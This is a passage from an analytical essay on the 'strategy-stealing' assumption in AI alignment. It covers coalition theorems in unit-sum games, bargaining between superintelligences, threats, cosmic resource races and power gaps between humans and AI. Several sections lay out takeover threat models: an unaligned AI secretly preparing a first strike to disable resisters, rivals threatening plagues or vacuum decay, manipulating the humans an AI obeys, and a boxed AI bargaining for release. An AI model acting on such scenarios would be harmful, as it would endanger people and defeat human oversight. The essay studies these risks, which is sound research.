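Unlike players in Hex, several AIs competing for the universe can all act at once, and each might end up with a share instead of winning or losing outright. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* uses symmetry in a game closer to this situation.

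In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and gets a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. They can also depend on a fact x that the players don't know, such as which stars have the most useful planets. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, and its policy gives the probability of each combination of actions they might take.

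To apply this to AIs, we can treat each player as one unit of resources. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources is then one player out of 100, and the humans are a coalition of 99.

Taylor proved that large majorities can protect themselves by copying. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows its opponents' policy. It can then expect to get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever x turns out to be. The proof has four steps:

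1. The majority divides itself into groups, each the same size as the opposing coalition. At least k − 1 of these groups will fit, and any players left over can do anything.
2. Each group follows the opponents' policy, making its own random choices. If the opponents would roll a die to pick a star, each group rolls a separate die.
3. Every group is now in the same position as the opponents, so by symmetry they all expect the same share.
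4. Including the opponents, there are at least k groups with equal expected shares. The opponents therefore expect at most 1/k, and the majority expects the rest.

If 99 players face one opponent, all 99 can copy the opponent's policy. Each of the 100 players then expects 1% of the prize, so the majority expects 99%, even if it doesn't understand why the policy works. This guarantee only holds on average. If the game gave everything to one lucky player, the opponent would still win 1% of the time.

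The guarantee is weaker when the groups don't fit evenly:

| Majority | Opponents | Full copies | Players left over | Share the majority can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 66.7% |
| 65 | 35 | 1 | 30 | 50% |
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

With 65 players against 35, the majority can make only one full copy, so it can guarantee only half of the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no strategy could improve this guarantee for all symmetric games, because in some of them a majority of almost two thirds can't get more than half.

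This can happen in a small game where five players each put in a dollar and choose red or blue. Those who choose the less popular color split all the money, and if everyone chooses the same color, they all get their dollar back. Two players form a coalition, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. If the other three all choose the same color, the pair wins all five dollars. If the three split two and one, the less popular color has one player from each side, so each side gets $2.50. The three can therefore never get more than half, even if they see the pair's choices first. With 100 players and 35 colors, a coalition of 35 can limit the other 65 to at most half the money by each choosing a different color.

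### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees nothing to minorities, and another of Taylor's results shows why. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with more than half of the players can secretly choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so together the outsiders expect less than 0.1% of the prize. A friendly AI with 40% of the resources therefore can't count on 40% of the future, even in a symmetric game.

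In the number game, the majority's advantage depends on secrecy. If the outsiders learned the number, they would pick it too, and everyone would get an equal share. Taylor notes that small coalitions may find it easier to spy on large ones than the reverse. Copying is safer in this respect, because each group has to coordinate only among its own members and needs no more secrecy than its opponents do.

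But the majority does have to know its opponents' policy. If x is known and the players have a limited number of options, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the majority also has a single policy that guarantees the same share whatever its opponents do. That policy might require the whole majority to coordinate in secret, however, and it may be hard to find.

Taylor questions how an agent could copy a plan that depends on its rival's location. Suppose a paperclip maximizer plans to mine the iron under its factory. A friendly AI on another continent can't use that plan, but it could copy a more general one, such as "mine the most valuable deposit nearby", if it first worked out which features of the original mattered. Taylor suggests treating actions in the game as ways of turning an agent's situation into a plan for gaining resources. She adds that it isn't obvious how to interpret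 a rival's policy in this way so that others can copy it.

Some plans also work only for whoever carries them out first. Two AIs can both plan to claim the richest asteroid, but only one can get it. The game can still be symmetric if each has an equal chance of arriving first, but if one starts much closer, it isn't symmetric and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Christiano's assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* begins with a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. We might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like. Taylor's argument would support this hope if humans could form 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous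 strategy to capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future".

Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later how to use it. Energy, factories and computing power are flexible, but a galaxy full of paperclips isn't. This matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, while a paperclip maximizer does. Humans who copied the maximizer would gather resources as it does, but stop before turning them into paperclips.

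Strategy-stealing would only require humans to find and carry out a strategy that worked about as well as the AI's. Despite the name, they wouldn't have to spy on the AI or imitate it.

Christiano's case for the assumption starts with what people today can change about the distant future. He thinks it will depend on what is physically possible and on how much weight different preferences have. People can do little about what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but human decisions might change the date by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Apart from causing extinction, people therefore affect the distant future mostly by changing how much weight different preferences have.

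Preferences gain influence largely because the agents who hold them control resources, and strategies for gaining resources are usually easy to copy. If an unaligned AI makes money by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can do the same and spend the money on different goals.

Other strategies depend on how many agents share one's values. For example, an agent might do well by working mainly with others who want the same things, but another agent can copy this only if its own values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies, but not the other way around. This fits Taylor's results, whose guarantees apply only to majorities.

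He is less sure about politics. A parliament might have obscure rules that help some members advance their values in ways the others can't copy. The others might need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and even then it isn't clear that strategy-stealing would work.

Christiano acknowledges that there is no clean argument for the assumption. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that humans might not be able to build aligned AIs at all. He says the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it were true and then study the exceptions.

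The theorem is about a symmetric game in which nothing can be destroyed, so it doesn't settle whether the approximation is that good. How closely the real world resembles such a game is a matter of judgment. Christiano's judgment is useful in practice because it makes the goal of alignment research more modest. An aligned AI would only have to be as good at gaining flexible influence for humans as unaligned AIs are at gaining influence for themselves.

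He also thinks a large human majority would have better options than copying. For example, it could stop the minority from doing something harmful. The humans might then keep more than 99% of the future, which the theorem allows because it sets only a minimum for the majority's share.

### A property of training methods

Other writers have used the term more broadly. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied it to a single AI system or training method. He calls a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at producing AIs for any of the goals we might want them to pursue.

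To compare goals, Hubinger ranks possible courses of action by how well they would achieve each goal, giving more weight to simpler courses of action. If an AI does as well as a random choice from the top 1/1,024 of this ranking, it has 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If it does only as well as a random choice from the top 1/16, it has 4 bits. A training method compatible with strategy-stealing would produce AIs with about the same number of bits for every goal, so a method that produced 10-bit AIs for making money and 4-bit AIs for making people happy would not be compatible. Since the measure uses rankings, a method doesn't fail just because some goals are inherently harder to achieve.

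In Hubinger's example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has an AI that tries to do whatever he asks. He wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. The AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other goals, perhaps because financial success is easier to measure. Pichai might give the AI a lot of power to earn more, without realizing that his other values will lose out in the long run. He might also have little choice if Google's competitors were using similar AIs.

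This problem could arise even with only one AI in the world, but it also affects competition between AIs. If training made paperclip maximizers more capable than friendly AIs, a friendly AI would be worse at planning than a paperclip maximizer with the same resources, so it couldn't copy the maximizer's strategies.

### Superintelligences of similar power

Christiano's assumption is about an AI and a group of humans, who might not be able to find or carry out the AI's best plans. The assumption is easier to defend for superintelligences with similar resources, such as a paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer and a friendly AI.

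One reason is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. If all three AIs want the same resources, a good plan for getting them is useful to each. Their plans would differ only at the end, when one made paperclips, another made staples and the third made what humans value.

The other reason is that each AI could find any plan the others could. If the AIs are equally good at planning, a problem too hard for one will usually be too hard for the others. The best plan might be impossibly hard to find, as a winning move can be in the games Bodwin and Grossman studied, but the AIs only need plans that are about equally good.

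Suppose the paperclip maximizer starts with 40 units and each of the others with 30. If all three double their resources every year, their shares stay at 40%, 30% and 30%. Now suppose the paperclip maximizer finds a way to triple its resources each year, and the others take a year to match it. By then it has 120 units and they have 60 each, so its share has risen to 50%. If all three triple their resources every year from then on, the shares stay at 50%, 25% and 25%. Copying stops the paperclip maximizer from increasing its share further but doesn't restore the shares the others have lost. The AIs' shares would follow their starting resources only if each found new plans at about the same time as the others, or if delays were as likely to help one AI as another.

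The three AIs could also form alliances. In Taylor's number game, the paperclip and staple maximizers could agree on a secret number and leave the friendly AI with almost nothing. The friendly AI couldn't copy this, because it would have no majority to join. But either maximizer could instead ally with the friendly AI in the same way. So none of the three has an advantage because of its goals, though the AI left out would still lose badly.

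With only two AIs, the theorem is most informative when they are exactly matched. Each can then guarantee itself half by copying the other, so neither can expect more than half. If they start at 60–40, the larger can still guarantee itself only half, and the smaller can't guarantee itself anything. The theorem doesn't imply that they would end up at 60–40, though that is a natural guess.

### Who gets how much, and how much is wasted

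Strategy-stealing is about how resources are divided, while the argument for bargaining is about whether any are wasted. Neither implies the other. Two AIs that start with 60% and 40% of the resources could copy each other's strategies in an arms race, waste half of everything, and still split what was left 60–40. They could also make a deal that wasted nothing but gave one of them 95%. Taylor's theorem can't be used to judge how likely AIs are to avoid waste, because it applies to unit-sum games, where waste is impossible.

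If the AIs can copy each other's military strategies, each one's chance of winning a fight might roughly match its share of the resources. Those chances, along with the expected damage, determine what each AI expects to get if they fight instead of making a deal. This expected outcome is called the disagreement point, and it is the baseline for their bargaining.

In the running example, the Nash bargaining solution gave 58 of the 100 units to the AI with a 60% chance of winning. The table shows how closely such a deal would follow starting resources if each AI's chance of winning equaled its share of them:

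| Stronger AI's starting share | Its share of the deal if war would destroy 20 units | Its share of the deal if war would destroy 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 59.8% |
| 90% | 82% | 89.2% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 98.0% |

When war would do little damage, each AI's share under the deal is close to its share of the starting resources. When war would do more damage, the weaker AI gets more than its starting share, because the Nash solution gives each AI half of what war would have destroyed. An AI with 1% of the resources would get 10.8% of the total if it could start a war that destroyed 20 units. But an AI that small probably couldn't do so much damage, and the stronger AI might refuse an equal split.

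The odds of winning might not match the starting resources either. In some wars, as in the number game, the larger side might be almost certain to win. An AI with 60% of the resources would then expect nearly 80 units from the war that destroys 20, and its rival would expect almost none. The Nash solution would give the larger AI about 90 units and its rival about 10.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs' shares of space depend only partly on their power. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's leaders, who are much more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4. But both unaligned AIs can ask for more than their power would justify, because they know that the friendly AI, Elara-3, is more afraid of war than they are.

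## Where different goals give some agents strategies that others cannot copy

A paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer and a friendly AI could usually copy each other's plans, because all three want the same iron and energy. But their goals also affect which risks they will take, which threats they can safely make and what they have to protect. *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, many of which come from such differences.

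The researcher Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven into three overlapping groups. In the first, some goals make influence easier to gain than others do. In the second, agents can destroy value or fail to protect it, which cannot happen in a unit-sum game. In the third, humans care about more than their long-run influence.

| How the assumption could fail | Group | Does it matter between superintelligences? |
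|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable AIs but not aligned ones | Easier goals | Not once a friendly one exists |
| 2. Values drift from one generation to the next | None | Probably not |
| 3. Institutions pursue their own ends, such as short-term metrics | Easier goals | Probably not |
| 4. Humans have to stay alive, so rivals can threaten them | Easier goals; other cares | Yes, for a friendly AI |
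| 5. Rivals can manipulate the humans an AI obeys | Easier goals; other cares | Yes, if it obeys living humans |
| 6. Some values are easier to talk people into | Easier goals; other cares | Only if humans still hold power |
| 7. A small group can threaten to destroy everything | Not unit-sum | Yes |
| 8. Some agents take risks that others won't | Not unit-sum | Yes |
| 9. Simple goals are easier to coordinate around | Easier goals | Yes |
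| 10. Much of our influence may be inside simulations | None | Unclear |
| 11. Humans spend resources on things besides long-run influence | Other cares | Yes, for a friendly AI |

The first failure on Christiano's list is that every smart AI might want paperclips, in which case building one would be a good strategy only for people who also wanted paperclips. If a friendly superintelligence already exists, somebody has solved that problem, but the other failures on the list could still put it at a disadvantage.

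### Simple goals are easier to combine

Two AIs, one maximizing paperclips and the other staples, can write a compromise between their goals into a successor's code. Humans who don't yet know what they want can't specify their goals that precisely, so they would need some way of governing shared resources instead. Christiano describes a world where unaligned AIs form one very efficient coalition while the human majority can't form coalitions that work as well.

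Suppose the paperclip and staple maximizers have 30 units each and the friendly AI has 40. If merging lets the two maximizers get 20% more out of what they have, they have the equivalent of 72 units, and the friendly AI's share falls modestly, from 40% to about 36%. But if merging lets them grow 3% faster every year, the friendly AI's share falls to about 25% after 24 years and keeps falling.

Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence can also pool their resources. They could divide whatever the pool produces, or hold a lottery for control of it. They could also postpone the lottery, which would give everyone time to become wiser and make deals before anyone knew who would win. He adds that these methods work much better among people who have similar values or trust each other to behave decently.

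A friendly AI couldn't trust a paperclip maximizer in that way, but it might still be able to join the merger without explaining human values to anyone. The successor could run all the mines and factories and give the friendly AI 40% of what they produced. The friendly AI would lose only the gains that depend on having a single, fully specified goal.

### Caring about the present

Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in influencing the long-run future. Humans have the other 99% but invest only a tenth of it, or 9.9% of the world's resources. The AI might then end up with about 9% of the long-run influence instead of 1%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and notes that a majority could take some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

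Dai thought this was too glib. He argued in a comment on the post that if humans would, on reflection, want to give the long run more weight, even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he also worried about people not understanding or caring about the distant future. He particularly worried that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

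A friendly superintelligence could probably keep this loss small, since looking after everyone on Earth would take a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. The loss would matter more if this spending grew with the AI's wealth. Suppose two equally matched AIs double their resources every year, but the friendly one then gives up a tenth of its total each year for present needs. After ten years, its share of their combined resources would have fallen from 50% to about 26%.

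A rival could also attack a friendly AI through the people it looks after. It could threaten to release an engineered plague, which wouldn't matter to a staple maximizer. If the friendly AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival could also try to change what that person wants. Christiano thinks the AI could defend against both, in extreme cases by storing people and reviving them later, or by cutting them off from uncontrolled conversation, though most people would hate to live that way.

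Dai saw a deeper conflict between obeying humans and competing well. An AI that respects its users' wishes may also have to respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy that an unaligned AI would use. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection. They would want the AI to gather useful resources even if they couldn't tell which resources those were. Dai and another commenter, Issa Rice, still found it unclear how an AI could follow those preferences without sometimes making its actual user unhappy.

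A friendly AI might also have moral limits. In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a talk on whether good values would survive long-run competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a paperclip maximizer is willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive strategy might also involve a lot of suffering, for example if the cheapest workers were minds that suffered. A friendly AI could work out the same strategy, but using it would defeat part of its purpose.

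### Threats that only some agents can afford

Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority cannot copy this threat.

Threats favor the small group because the large group has much more to lose. Suppose the small group has 1 unit, the large group has 99, and the small group commits to destroying everything unless it gets 50. It is risking 1 unit to gain 49, so the threat is worth making if the large group is more than 2% likely to give in. The large group could make a similar threat and demand all 100 units, but it would be risking 99 units to gain 1, so it would have to be more than 99% sure of success.

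Differences in goals can produce the same imbalance between AIs of equal size. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI have 50 units each, and either can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets 80. The maximizer scores destruction as 0 because it would get no paperclips. Suppose the friendly AI scores it as −100 because everyone would also die.

| | Paperclip maximizer | Friendly AI |
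|---|---|---|
| Should make the threat if the chance that its rival gives in is above | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Should give in to the threat if the chance that its rival means it is above | 60% | 20% |

The friendly AI is worse at blackmail and more vulnerable to it. It could try to deter threats by committing never to reward them, but its rival might commit first.

All of this assumes that an agent could destroy the universe, or at least a large part of it. One way might be vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at around 40%, based on the views of the best-informed people they had heard from. If that estimate is right, an AI with 1% of the resources might be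 dangerous enough to demand half.

Christiano has no strong view on how serious such threats are, though he can imagine them mattering a lot. He is less worried about recklessness, in which some agents gain by using productive technologies that might accidentally destroy the world. He thinks causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident, but says this depends on technology and could change.

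Finnveden pointed out that small groups also have less reason to spend resources on everyone's safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accident will destroy everything, and preventing it would take 2 units of resources. Prevention is worth 9 units to an AI that has 90, but only 1 unit to an AI that has 10, so only the larger AI will spend the 2 units. If this happens ten times, the larger AI will be down to 70 units while the smaller one still has 10. The smaller AI's share will have risen from 10% to 12.5% without it making any threats.

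### Dai's button game

In April 2026, more than six years after Christiano's post, Dai proposed a small game to show how strategy-stealing can fail. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. B cares only about its own victory. A would rather win but is also fairly happy if B does:

| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender and let B win. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

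To find out what happens, we start at the end and work backward:

1. If both players pass, B expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
2. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is better than passing or surrendering. So B will press if it gets the chance.
3. On A's turn, passing means that B will press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

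B wins and nobody presses the button. The result is Pareto-efficient, because any other result would be worse for B. Nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted, but A loses completely, even though it had the same button and moved first.

A surrenders, and so loses, only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8. If A cared as little about B winning as B does about A winning, it would press the button and win 60% of the time. A could copy B's strategy of pressing whenever it gets the chance, but that would be worse by A's own values.

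A commitment could reverse the result. If A could bind itself to press unless B gave up its button, B would give it up, because an even chance of winning is better than getting nothing. But B might bind itself first, and then the two would be in a commitment race.

The game describes a conflict better when one side partly shares the other's values. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might be like this, if one would much rather see the other succeed than risk human extinction and the other cares only about winning. The game doesn't describe a friendly AI facing a paperclip maximizer very well, because the friendly AI would see little value in a universe of paperclips and would press the button.

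### Is the long run close to unit-sum?

Dai was puzzled that the strategy-stealing assumption was so popular among AI safety researchers, because he thought the world, and technological races in particular, were obviously not zero-sum. (Zero-sum and unit-sum mean the same thing here.) Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers he had in mind, replied that the assumption is reasonable under certain conditions. He argued that if alignment were almost completely solved, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for people who care mainly about resources in the very long run, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay.

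Another commenter thought that people who invoke the assumption are usually looking for specific reasons it might fail, rather than taking it for granted. The commenter counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures that depend on the game not being unit-sum.

Dai gave three reasons to doubt that the long run is close to unit-sum. First, large wars could destroy much of the available resources, and even the possibility of war would let some agents make threats that more altruistic ones couldn't copy. Second, resources might be worth more when one agent owns them all. For example, a black hole's capacity to absorb waste heat grows with the square of its mass, so one large black hole has twice the capacity of two with half its mass. If that capacity limited how much computing an AI could do, dividing the universe in two would halve its total value. Third, AIs might use up a lot of resources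 in a race to settle space.

Greenblatt thought that such a race was fairly unlikely to waste much and that agreements to avoid one should be particularly easy to reach. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't make the strategy-stealing assumption true, and gave his button game as an example.

### Burning one galaxy to claim another

To show how a race could waste resources, Dai suggested a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn on the race, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns c_A and B burns c_B, A ends up with

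(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

The first term is what A has left of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. A does best when burning slightly more would lose as much of the old galaxy as it would gain of the new one, which happens when c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1. Since the players are in the same position, they burn the same amount, and solving the equation gives a quarter of a galaxy each. Each keeps a quarter of the old galaxy and wins half of the new one, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy evenly instead of racing, each would have had 1.

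The race therefore destroys a quarter of everything they could have had, even though neither gains on the other. The strategy-stealing assumption correctly predicts their shares here, but both players would have preferred a deal. The deal would need enforcing, because if neither burned anything, either could take nearly the whole new galaxy by secretly burning a tiny amount.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that burning more always wins more territory. Suppose instead that burning 0.01 of a galaxy was enough to launch the fastest possible probes, and burning more gained nothing. Each player would burn 0.01 and end up with 0.99. Greenblatt similarly thought that a very small fraction of an AI's resources could send out an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed, so a race wouldn't waste much. But he said he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be completely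 wrong.

### How much a race would waste

The idea that a race could use up much of the universe goes back to Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists spread from star to star as each colony sends out probes called seeds. A star belongs to whoever gets there first, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonists start with varied values and act independently. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who kept up the highest average speed, whatever the original settlers wanted. On average, only one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another colony.

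Hanson's model predicts who reaches the frontier, but not what fraction of the universe they use up getting there. It even predicts large quiet regions of unused resources behind them. One commenter in the discussion with Dai had once thought that a race would probably waste most of the galaxy, but after spending time on the question the previous year put the chance at about 30%. The commenter noted that Hanson's results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources, for example if colonists used only the starlight emitted during the race.

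The physics of fast travel mostly supports Greenblatt. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how fast a civilization could launch probes if it could turn mass directly into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and burns the rest, the probes can reach √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Burning 90% of the mass gives 99.5% of light speed. Burning 99% gives 99.995%, which is only half a percent faster and leaves a tenth as much mass for probes. Interstellar dust and radiation set further limits. By Sandberg's estimates, a single solar system could supply enough mass and energy to send thousands of tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of light speed.

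A small difference in speed could still decide who gets a disputed galaxy. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is half a percent faster arrives about five million years earlier. In Sandberg's simplest race, two groups start together and can see each other's plans, and the one with more resources sends slightly faster probes to every destination. A group with 60% of the resources could therefore get every galaxy, whatever the two groups wanted. The smaller group has some chance if it can surprise the larger one or if both reach the speed limit.

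Once both sides reach the speed limit, the race could become wasteful in a different way. Each side can send more probes to raise the chance that one of its own arrives first. Sandberg notes that this could use up any amount of resources. After accepting that his argument about speed wasn't conclusive, Dai made a similar point that competitors could waste resources on more colony ships and on warships to escort them.

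Much then depends on how far a probe can travel in one trip. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, they need fuel only from near home, and most of the universe is still untouched when its final owner arrives. There would also be few generations of colonists, which leaves little time for evolution to favor faster settlers. But if long flights are too slow or unreliable, probes have to stop and refuel, and every new colony faces the choice in Dai's model again. Dai suggested that the limit on a single trip might be around ten times the typical distance between neighboring galaxies.

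It also matters how quickly colonists can use a star's energy. If they have to collect its light over billions of years, the frontier will be far away before they have used much of the star. Dai suggested that they could feed the star to small black holes to turn its mass into energy, which could let them use nearly all of it in time to join the next race. Nobody in the discussion had calculations that settled these points.

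### Agents that value only expansion

So far, both sides in the race have wanted to keep some of what they won. Carlsmith considers an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would consider this far too wasteful, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips.

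Dai's model shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose the friendly AI's rival is an expansionist that values a galaxy it has claimed equally whether it burns or keeps it. The expansionist burns its entire half galaxy because it loses nothing by doing so. The friendly AI's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then wins only 29% of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.59 of a galaxy in total, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. If it copied the expansionist and burned its whole half, it would win half of the new galaxy but have nothing left of the old one, for a total of 0.5.

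The two could still make a deal, because the friendly AI is burning 0.21 of a galaxy that both would like to save. If they split the savings equally, the friendly AI would end up with about 0.69 of a galaxy, whereas a deal with an ordinary rival would have given it 1. Bargaining therefore avoids the waste but doesn't remove the expansionist's advantage.

The advantage is much smaller when most of the universe is still unclaimed. If the two were competing for ten new galaxies, the friendly AI would do best to burn its whole half galaxy too. Each would claim five galaxies, and the friendly AI would have lost only the half galaxy it started with. A patient friendly AI could keep copying the expansionist for most of the race, and wait until there was little left to claim before using resources for what humans value.

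Carlsmith's locusts are harder to bargain with than this expansionist, because he imagines them valuing the burning of resources for its own sake. If they value burning no matter who does it, every bit of a galaxy that the friendly AI saves is a loss to them, so no deal can benefit both sides. Carlsmith is optimistic that agents can agree to avoid many races and wars that they would all regret. But he thinks strategy-stealing may fail in important ways that agreements can't fix, and locusts are his main example.

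Defense might help where agreements can't. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reached some resources first could defend them with few resources of their own, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Sandberg adds that a defender could threaten to destroy its resources before an invader took them, so invading would be a net loss. This threat wouldn't deter a locust that wanted them destroyed anyway. Defense might also be hard because the most efficient structures in space could be large and slow-moving, which would make them easy targets. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people tell him that defenders would have the advantage in space.

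Carlsmith also admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example. It would be very surprising if the strategy-stealing assumption held against every possible set of values, and he chose the values that caused the most trouble. A friendly AI needs to keep up only with rivals that actually exist, and neither paperclip maximizers nor staple maximizers are locusts. Greenblatt thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely. But Carlsmith suspects that competition gradually pushes agents toward such values, because agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake tend to gain more of both.

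He concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing locust-like agents from arising or from growing powerful. He finds this frightening too, since anyone with enough control to prevent them could also impose tyranny or stagnation. A paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer and a friendly AI would all have good reason to ban locusts, which would burn the resources each of them wants. But they would have to agree on the ban and build it into their probes before launch because, as Sandberg points out, nobody can enforce rules on colonies too far apart to affect each other.

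## Why the argument weakens when one side is far more powerful

Most of the bargains discussed so far are between AIs that could seriously harm each other. Humans facing a superintelligence, or a friendly AI that started a year after its rival, might have little to threaten and little to offer. Such a large gap in power can undermine the case for dividing resources, because the weaker side may be unable to copy the stronger side's plans, may get almost nothing from a deal, and may have no way to check whether the stronger side will keep its word.

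### Plans the weaker side can't copy

Christiano's view is that a majority can steal a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. Scale is part of the reason. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has 90 units of resources and the friendly AI has 10. If the friendly AI finds a good way to invest 10 units, the maximizer can do the same thing nine times over. If the maximizer finds a project that needs 30 units, the friendly AI can't start it alone. It could look for partners, but partners with other goals will want a share of the results.

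The weaker side may also have plenty of resources but lack the skill to use them as well. In Christiano's starting example, humans hold 99% of the world's resources, but an AI with the other 1% might find plans that no human would think of. As in Hex, an equally good strategy might exist, but humans might never find it. Watching the AI might not help, because they might not understand what it was doing, or might be too slow to copy it, like a day trader trying to copy a program that makes thousands of trades a second.

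*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the more hopeful observation that humans currently have all the power, meaning flexible influence over the future. For AIs to end up with all of it, humans would first have to give some up irreversibly, which they would presumably do only by mistake. But if the AIs were much more capable, people might not recognize the mistake until it was too late to correct.

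A hidden first strike could exploit such a mistake. Suppose an unaligned AI secretly prepares to disable everyone who could resist it. Humans have a matching plan to destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but they can use it only if they learn in time that the AI is hostile. If whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time, and humans have a 20% chance of discovering the plot, their chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Humans are at a disadvantage despite having equally good weapons because only the AI knows in advance that there will be a war. To have even odds, humans would need to discover half of such plots.

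However, an AI might not be confident enough to strike. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing a podcast discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence, notes that nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign on the actual target. A country with a large lead in AI would therefore struggle to be sure it could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that states can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that a rival would probably notice if AI progress took months or years to produce a decisive advantage. It accepts that a sudden breakthrough could take the rival by surprise.

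These arguments are mainly about states, which have cities to lose. Nuclear retaliation might deter an AI less if it had copies in many countries, though it would still need power plants and factories.

### A deal worth a thousandth of the prize

Even very unequal sides can both gain from a deal if fighting destroys something, but the weaker side's share can be very small. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has a 99.9% chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy only 0.01 of the 100 units. Humans can expect 0.001 × 99.99, or just under 0.10 units, from fighting. The maximizer can expect about 99.89, so it will give up at most 0.11 in a deal.

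| Maximizer's chance of winning | Units destroyed by war | What humans expect from war | The most humans could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| 95% | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The two sides together gain only 0.01 units by avoiding the war in the last row. If the maximizer would lose 0.02 units by negotiating and then checking that humans kept their side of the deal, it would do better to attack. This is why Goldstein limits his analysis of war between AIs and humans to AIs of roughly human-level power. The losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, so models of bargaining don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

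A tiny share of the universe could still matter a lot to humans. If the 100 units were a billion galaxies, 0.1 units would be a million galaxies. Most people would much rather have a few galaxies for certain than a one-in-a-thousand chance at nearly all of them. If human utility were the square root of the number of units, humans would accept as little as 0.0001 units, or a thousand galaxies, instead of fighting. The maximizer could then gain almost 0.11 units from a deal instead of at most 0.01, well above the 0.02 units that negotiating would use up.

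Humans' willingness to settle for little might therefore make a deal more likely when the gap in power is large. But this works only if humans still pose a real risk of defeat to the maximizer. If it were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, giving up even one galaxy would be a loss to it, and it would have no reason of its own to do so.

### A paperclip maximizer in a box

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, considers a case where humans seem to have a lot to offer. They have a paperclip maximizer locked in a computer, and it can't make any paperclips unless they let it out. They might offer to release it in return for half the universe. Half is much better than nothing, so the AI would seem to have a good reason to agree.

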